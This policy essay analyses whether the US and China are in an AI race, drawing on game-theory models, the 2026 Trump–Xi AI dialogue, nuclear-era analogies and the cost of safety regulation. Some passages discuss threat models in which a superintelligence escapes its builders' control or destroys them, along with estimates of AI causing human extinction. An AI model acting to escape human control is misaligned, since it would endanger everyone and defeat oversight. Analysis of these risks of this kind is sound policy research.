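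Control of standards is also largely zero-sum, since a country that has built its systems to one power's rules will find it expensive to change. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how, within about six weeks, the G7 seated AI executives beside heads of government in France, the United Nations gathered its 193 members in Geneva, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai. At that conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington and Beijing cannot both have full influence over those countries' rules. They could still share some standards, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and both would gain from reliable tests.

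### Stakes in which both can gain

Medicine is the clearest case where one country's gain from AI can also benefit others. Insilico Medicine, a company founded in Baltimore, used AI to find and design a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and tested it on 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less, according to a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. The trial was small, but if the drug works, it will work for patients in the United States as well as in China.

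In science, one country's progress in AI need not come at another's expense. In 2023, researchers at Huawei, which has been under American sanctions since 2019, published a weather model called Pangu-Weather in *Nature*. They had trained it on 39 years of European data. The European weather centre that supplied the data now publishes Pangu-Weather's forecasts beside those of models from Google and Nvidia.

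Productivity gains can cross borders too. Chesky said that Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant had cut the share of customers who needed a human agent by 15 per cent. The workers who used to answer those customers may well have lost out to automation, but not to China.

Trade in chips benefits both buyer and seller, or they would not trade. The Cairo Review says American controls cost chip companies, including Dutch and South Korean ones, hundreds of billions of dollars. It also criticizes supporters of the controls for almost never mentioning what AI could do for health care or climate science in China. Supporters can accept this criticism, which is fair, and still object to selling the chips because the same chips can be used for both medical and military purposes.

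### Stakes in which both can lose

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm because, he told The Washington Post in 1999, he thought a real attack would involve more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket launches. If a machine had passed the warning on without Petrov, or had fired in reply, both countries might have lost millions of people in an accident that neither wanted. AI that identifies targets or recommends strikes could make similar mistakes faster.

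Loss of control over AI would also harm both countries, whichever of them built the system. ABC News reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there was a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. The analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe was, but agreed that neither country would escape it.

Terrorists and criminals can misuse AI against either country. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some in health care and the emergency services, and demand ransoms. Someone with a downloaded model could do the same to Chinese hospitals. Each country therefore has reason to want good safeguards on the other's models as well as its own.

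### Why a shared gain can still look like a loss

Someone who accepts all these examples may still think that the contest is zero-sum overall. If both countries gain from a deal but China gains more, China may later use the difference against the United States. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the deal is worth

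U = V − k(W − V)

to the state, where k measures how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose that a sale of chips brings the United States $2 billion in benefits and China $3 billion. If the United States does not care about the gap, k is 0 and the sale is worth the full $2 billion. If k is 1, the sale is worth $1 billion, and if k is more than 2, the United States should refuse to sell even though it would make money.

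The value of k should depend on what the partner can do with the extra gain. It should be close to zero for weather forecasts and high for missile guidance. For advanced AI chips, it depends on whether a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance. Nvidia's executives argue as if k were low and Amodei argues as if it were very high, which explains much of their disagreement about selling chips to China.

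*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes three expert views, which differ on whether one country's gain is another's loss. Some experts expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all the others. On this view almost every stake is zero-sum, because anything that helps a rival build AI helps it overpower everyone else. A second group expects people to lose control of superintelligence, in which case everybody loses, whoever builds it. A third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power, which would leave the usual mix of shared gains and rivalry.

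The fourth premise's claim that one side's gain is the other's loss depends mostly on the third premise, that whoever arrives first will dominate. The evidence that a lead of a few months would bring dominance is weak. If it would not, the United States and China have opposing interests over Taiwan, weapons, markets and influence, but share interests in preventing disease, accidents and crime.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

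The United States and China have found a few things to agree on, which two rivals in a purely zero-sum contest could not do. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

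The first session took place in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and concentrated on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results:

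- The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The name refers to AI of any kind, and the Chinese text calls it simply the AI Dialogue.
- The next exchange would take place by November 2026, or in November, according to the Chinese version.
- The two countries would open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' wordings, which are nearly identical apart from the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

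The published terms set no limits on the power of AI models, the chips used to train them or AI weapons, and they do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, but these could range from a stolen model to an AI agent attacking a power grid.

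The Dialogue gives China somewhere to discuss AI safety but sets no rules, which is what American officials wanted. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Cairo Review had argued in 2025 that no worldwide safety rules could work without China and that American policy was keeping China out.

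### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said in a New York speech that the two sides expected to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be more practical than exchanging views. It would also be delicate, because a good test of whether a model can build a cyberweapon contains some information about how to build one.

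Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the Dialogue that month, so the leaders' meeting may have taken its place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

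The main result on AI came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If he is right, this goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua does not mention the new agreement, and Bessent described it loosely. In the AsiaOne report, he refers at one point to any military decision and at another only to major operations. The second version might allow a commander to approve an attack by a thousand drones and then let them choose their own targets.

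Putin joined Trump and Xi for talks that day. He offered to cooperate on AI governance, but Xiong (2026), in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, does not list AI among the subjects of their joint declaration. The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war but made no arms control commitments. Putin conceded afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

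### Whether the talks change the rivalry

Sceptics think talks that set no limits do not change the rivalry. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition "remains unchanged" and that later meetings would manage tensions without resolving them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

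Events in November support the sceptics. The American rule restricting China's access to rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent presented the military agreement as a major achievement, but said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Even support for the talks can have a competitive motive. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued that AI safety talks would let Washington see Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing.

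But rivals can avoid a disaster while still competing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The arms race continued after that, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew more than ninefold by 1986. But the hotline was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when President Johnson used it to explain American naval movements that Moscow might have taken for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing likewise need a habit of talking before something goes wrong.

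China's record of not answering calls gives the sceptics a better argument. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and the Pentagon said Beijing declined the call. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the new AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

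## How belief in a race changes what the competitors do

A mistaken belief in an AI race can start a real one. The American and Chinese governments know little about each other's plans for AI, so each acts on guesses. If American officials believe that China is racing to AGI, they will probably hurry American companies along and restrict Chinese ones. Chinese officials may then decide that they have to race too, even if they had not planned to.

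### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what the home country gets in two versions of this game, which differ only in what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back.

| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Only the home country races | 3 | 5 |
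| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, let *q* be the probability that the rival will hold back. By holding back, the home country can expect 4*q*. By racing, it can expect 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which comes to *q* + 2. Holding back is therefore better if

4*q* > *q* + 2, or *q* > 2/3.

A government that is 70 per cent sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, but one that is only 60 per cent sure should race, even though its interests are the same in both cases. If a speech or an intelligence report lowers its confidence from 70 to 60 per cent, it will start racing. A rival that notices will race as well, so the government's belief that its rival was racing, which was false at first, becomes true. Each then gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had if both had held back.

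In the prisoner's dilemma, if *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, racing brings 3*q* + 2 and holding back brings 4*q*. Racing is better for any value of *q*, so alarming speeches cannot start the race and reassurance cannot stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the case for racing has the same structure.

People who argue about the race framing are partly arguing about which game the two countries are in. They will rate the payoff from racing alone as high if they expect the winner to dominate the world and keep control of its AI, and as low if they expect a war or an AI that nobody controls. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the usual case for racing as "we" must build AGI because otherwise "they" will, which would be worse. In the trust dilemma, this is a good reason to race only if "they" are likely to build it.

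### What decides which game it is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, worked out when each game applies. In their model, the country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If one country accelerates and the other keeps to a careful pace, the careful one still has a probability *x* of arriving first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. A country whose rival is being careful can raise its expected reward by accelerating, and the increase is

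gain = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which works like the trust dilemma.

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and a careful country still has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The gain from racing is then 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If the harm from racing is 1, both countries race. If the harm is 3, the model's payoffs imply that a country should hold back when the chance of its rival holding back is above 1.8/3, or 60 per cent. If the harm is 6, that threshold falls to 30 per cent. A government that takes the dangers of AI more seriously can therefore hold back with less trust in its rival.

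The researchers also modeled the two countries choosing their pace over many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. If careful development earns more in the meantime than racing ahead alone, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. So believing that AGI is close can make countries race even if they have learned nothing new about each other.

The model assumes that the countries are identical, that one of them is certain to build AGI, and that both agree on all the numbers. The last assumption is the least realistic. If Washington thinks the cost is small and Beijing thinks it is large, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race as well. One convinced government can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. The model also assumes that governments set the pace, although in the United States companies mostly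 set it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the racers' own assumptions lead to the trust dilemma. If superintelligence would let one country defeat every other, other nuclear powers have reason to attack the project before it is finished. The AI could also escape control and destroy the country that built it, or the few people who commanded it could use it to overthrow their government. Racing alone is therefore worth much less than it seems. In the paper's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a race between both 1, and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so inspections that caught most cheating would be enough to make restraint the better choice.

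That conclusion depends on racing alone being worth as little as 2, and nobody has measured any of these payoffs. But in another of their examples, the decision to build depends on beliefs about the rival. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think both outcomes are equally bad, they will build it, even at a 10 per cent risk to human survival. If they put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5 per cent instead, they won't.

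### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford paper, models what happens once teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

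Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to *d* below the leader's. If it does, it can expect *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will accept second place as long as

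*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's level of safety can therefore be at most *d*/*e*, and never more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The risk increases only because the teams dread each other's success more, since neither has become more capable or less skilled at safety.

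The model also gives the average risk over all possible leads. If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A race is more dangerous when teams know about their own and each other's capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. This is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's hope that inspections could prevent a race, because they want countries to know whether a rival is racing at all, rather than how good its AI is. Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous too. With five teams that know everything about each other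 and have enmity of 1, the modelled chance of disaster is 83 per cent.

These percentages are useful for showing the direction of the effect, not as forecasts. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful, that skimping on safety always saves time, that all teams dislike each other equally, and that they all calculate perfectly. They left out laws, inspectors and customers who prefer safe products. A campaign that convinces Americans that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe raises *e*, which in the model makes even the leader less careful.

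Supporters of export controls can use the same formula, because a longer lead also allows more safety. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 even at enmity 1. Aschenbrenner makes this argument when he says a healthy lead would give American laboratories time to make their AI safe. But a policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would leave safety unchanged.

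High enmity may also be justified. A German atomic monopoly in 1944, for example, would have been appalling. Even so, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In the model's terms, he put enmity below 1, the level at which a rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe, while people who said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War put it above 1.

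### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. For most of the war, the people running the Manhattan Project "firmly believed that they were in a race with Germany", according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

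Germany dropped out of the race for the atomic bomb just as the United States was committing itself to it. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) dates Hitler's decision against a crash programme to June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists had estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked at about the same time. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that the Germans kept doing research but never built up an industrial programme.

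General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later recalled that until he had proof to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its industry. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous". In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American intelligence mission in Europe, concluded from captured evidence that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. They tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

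The United States mistakenly believed in 1942 that it was racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, but the mistake was reasonable, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article concedes. The Manhattan Project used 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, which was little to spend to avoid a possible Nazi monopoly on the bomb. But once the United States had built the factories and hired the people for a race, it continued the work even after discovering that it had no rival.

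The United States sped up its work on the atomic bomb to beat Germany, which was not racing. American fear did not push Germany into building a bomb, because Germany did not know how far the Americans had got. When German physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima, some of them at first refused to believe it. The American effort helped the Soviet Union, which learned about it through spies and copied the American design.

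### The missile gap

Belief in a "missile gap" was much less reasonable, and it was public. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans became convinced that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts with what happened. In late 1957, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 of these missiles in 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, and it never had more in service than the United States during the supposed gap.

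The mistake about Soviet missiles arose partly from misread estimates. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and many people took them as predictions of how many it would build. People could easily make the same mistake about China, which could concentrate its chips on a single AGI project but has not visibly done so.

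The error also benefited people on both sides. The Air Force, whose forecasts were consistently the highest, wanted more missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election, relying on the Air Force's numbers over those he heard from Eisenhower's officials. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number did not matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. People who gain from fear of a rival can therefore reinforce that rival's boasts, and the boasts can reinforce their warnings, without any contact between the two. AI companies' warnings about China and Chinese officials' boasts about Chinese AI could work in the same way.

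Soon after taking office, Kennedy's administration learned that the missile gap did not exist, but it still expanded the missile programme it had inherited. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then quickly built up its own force and passed the American total around 1970, creating a gap like the one Americans had feared about ten years earlier. Moscow had other reasons to build, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so historians cannot tell how many of those missiles were built in response to American ones.

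Americans can judge Chinese AI better than they could judge Soviet missiles, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them. Americans still can't easily judge what the Chinese government intends, or whether anyone in China is keeping a stronger model secret.

### What Americans and Chinese have made of each other's moves

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that a security dilemma is especially severe when a rival cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. The two are hard to tell apart in AI, because the same data centre can train a model to patch software or to attack it. American officials describe export controls as a way to keep dangerous technology from China's army, but in Beijing they look like an attempt to keep China poor and weak.

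Liu and Widder found this split in how the two sides talked about the Nvidia chips behind DeepSeek's R1. In a report, the House committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips to get round the export controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua described the controls as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry, and said that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that they could hold China back. R1 gave Washington a reason to tighten the controls and Beijing a reason to depend less on foreign chips, and both conclusions sharpened the rivalry.

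Members of the public were often less interested in national victory. On Reddit, an American discussion site, people mentioned the chip mainly when discussing Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Although DeepSeek's R1 model had needed much less computing power than people expected, American officials treated it as a reason to build data centres faster.

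Liu and Widder conclude from this that the commentary does not describe an actual race. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they studied what people said about one company's model, and people who post about AI on Reddit and Zhihu are not typical of either country. Their comparison does show that officials who already believe in a race can find support for it in almost any news.

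China responded to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 by calling for cooperation rather than announcing a race of its own. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) dates the response to 26 July, three days after the plan came out. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that day that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China had scheduled the conference long before and had probably drafted the proposal before it saw the American plan. Still, Li presented China as the country that shares, which wins support among governments that dislike hearing about American dominance.

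A clearer case of words changing behaviour came the same month, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was selling China only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The regulators also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so the remarks may only have given them an opportunity to do that.

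Actions such as American controls on chip exports have probably mattered more than speeches. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese-made chips, even though these were slower and had worse software. Those chips went from almost none of China's AI chip market before 2023 to more than 40 per cent, according to Straight Arrow News' *The US is winning the AI race*. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying American chips to China speeds up its search for replacements. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers now have good reason to want a fully independent supply chain.

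So the case that calling AI development a race is making it one is fairly strong for chips. It is weak for AGI, because there is still little public sign that China's government has begun to race for it, even after years of Americans saying that it had. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may come to feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

### Losing the race, losing control and going to war

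Rendall and colleagues think a race would expose the United States to three dangers. It might lose the race, since starting one doesn't guarantee winning it. It might lose control of its AI, because a race leaves less time for safety research, makes researchers more secretive and puts the least careful developer in the lead. It might also end up in a war.

Uncertainty adds to the danger of war. Each side can count the other's missiles but can't measure its AI ability, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win. Governments short of time might also hand more decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, meant to ensure that missiles would be launched even if an attack had killed the leadership.

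The other route to war is preventive attack, in which a country strikes a rival now because it expects to be helpless later. Katzke and Futerman think a country could race to superintelligence without much risk of such an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. Otherwise, rivals might use hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping the fighting would stay limited. Some American statements make such an attack easier to contemplate. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would sound more like a threat in Moscow, which lost an empire that year, and in Beijing, where the Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse closely to avoid repeating it.

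Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Leaders tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's data centres while their work appears harmless. But they think the danger of an attack would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and those missiles would have changed the balance of power much less than a superintelligence could.

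Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a more likely place for a war to start. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This shows what the moderator expected, but is weak evidence of what China would do. Sabotage seems more probable than invasion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a single round between the United States and China. In the model, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

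Beijing also has no reason to risk such an attack unless it thinks superintelligence would let America dominate the world. Persuasive claims that the winner takes everything therefore make racing seem more necessary to Washington and stopping the American programme seem more urgent to Beijing.

### What the framing did not cause

China was trying to catch up long before American executives talked about a race. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and published its AI plan in 2017. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that same year. China imports most of its advanced chips from companies the US can control, so it would want its own chips whatever Americans said. Its AI plan was partly a reaction to Western progress, above all to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best players of the board game Go in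 2016 and 2017.

The order in which the two countries' language turned hostile gives critics of the race framing more support. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. It found that American language about China turned lastingly hostile in March 2018, when President Trump announced his first tariffs aimed at China, and that Chinese language about the United States did so only in May 2019, when he blacklisted Huawei. Chinese writers may therefore have been responding more to what the United States did than to what it said. The study covers the whole relationship, not only AI. The Party also controls what most Chinese publications print, so the delay may show when Beijing decided to allow hostile language.

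Export controls may have been worth it even if they pushed China to make its own chips. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire treats DeepSeek's V4 as evidence that the controls were working. If China would have built its own chip industry anyway, controls that delay its AI by some months harm the United States less than their critics think.

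Underestimating a real rival can also do harm. Vince Houghton, a historian of intelligence, points out that American intelligence correctly found in 1944 that Germany would not have an atomic bomb in time, but then failed to foresee how soon the Soviet Union would have one. A similar reversal followed the missile gap. Wohlstetter (1974) examined 51 predictions that two US defence secretaries made to Congress about Soviet forces not yet under construction. He found that in the years after the gap, American officials tended to underestimate how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would have, even though it became common wisdom that they always overestimated.

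## Whether the race is a reason to avoid regulation or a slowdown

The race claim's fifth premise, that the United States should speed up, regulate lightly and hold China back, does not follow from the other four. Suppose that China wants AGI, is six months behind, would dominate the world if it got there first, and has interests wholly opposed to America's. Losing the lead would then be terrible, but a rule that delayed American companies by a week would not erase a six-month lead. The argument also needs the premise that regulation or a slowdown would use up the lead.

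Whether the race is a reason to avoid regulation or a slowdown depends on the proposal. A country can adopt a rule and stay ahead if the rule delays it by fewer months than it leads by. A rule that causes a longer delay may still be worth having if it makes a catastrophe much less likely. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, came closest to stating this comparison when he ordered AI into more military systems. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether he is right depends on the size of both risks.

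### Three campaigns against AI rules

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that rules with such consequences for American competitiveness and national security should be made at the federal level, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. He presumably had China in mind, since Altman had named it in The Washington Post a month earlier. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by leaving the state. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

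Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and he did not mention China. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It took effect in January 2026. Any slowdown it caused among American companies was too small to notice in a year when, by Amodei's account, AI began to advance drastically faster.

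Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws talked about China much more openly in their 2025 campaign. That May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Many of these senators believed that America was in a race with China, but they also wanted to protect state laws on child safety or musicians' voices. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

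In May 2026 opponents of regulation used the race argument against a planned executive order on AI safety, and the Trump administration postponed the order. Because a presidential order applies nationwide, the objection about a patchwork of state rules did not apply, and the only remaining argument was that federal safety rules would themselves make America lose its lead.

### What safety rules would cost

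In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety regulation would reduce America's lead. He accepted for the sake of argument that there is a race, and took America's advantage in compute, about ten to one, to be worth one to two years. He then looked at SB 53, a similar New York bill called the RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law. All three mainly require the largest companies to publish policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

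The cost of the tests is the easiest to estimate. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such testing, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for rules that safety campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together these would raise the cost of training by 2 per cent, reducing the advantage from 10 to 10/1.02, or about 9.8.

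His figures also imply a cost in time. Models improve roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to train them. If a tenfold advantage is worth *T* years, a rule that raises training costs by a fraction *c* therefore loses

time = *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*).

With *T* between one and two years, the results are:

| Added to the cost of training | Compute advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
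| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| 25% | 8 times | 5 to 10 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The least certain number in the estimate is the cost of training GPT-6. If it were $1 billion, the same $25 million of testing would be 2.5 per cent of that cost, and ten times as much testing would be 25 per cent. The ten-to-one advantage is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's figures for April 2025 imply five to one, but a smaller starting advantage would not change the number of days lost by much.

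A more serious problem is that some rules delay releases. If a law made companies wait three months before releasing a model, more chips would not shorten the wait, and three months is the entire American lead on the lowest estimates for 2026 and over a third of it on the highest. None of the measures whose costs Alexander estimated has such a waiting period. While waiting, a company can still use the new model to help build the next one. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos Preview from the public for more than three months in 2026 and was still among the leaders afterwards.

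Alexander thinks that chip exports matter far more than safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with large legal sales of advanced chips. Anyone who fears a 2 per cent loss from safety testing should be alarmed by a fall from 10 times to twice, yet David Sacks opposed safety rules and favoured sales. Sacks could answer that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, but he would then no longer be arguing that every bit of the lead matters.

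Alexander does not defend every AI law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law applies to thousands of users, some of them small, and may discourage them from using AI at all. If the country that uses AI most widely gains the most from it, as Jeffrey Ding's history of technology suggests, these rules could set America back more than any safety test at OpenAI.

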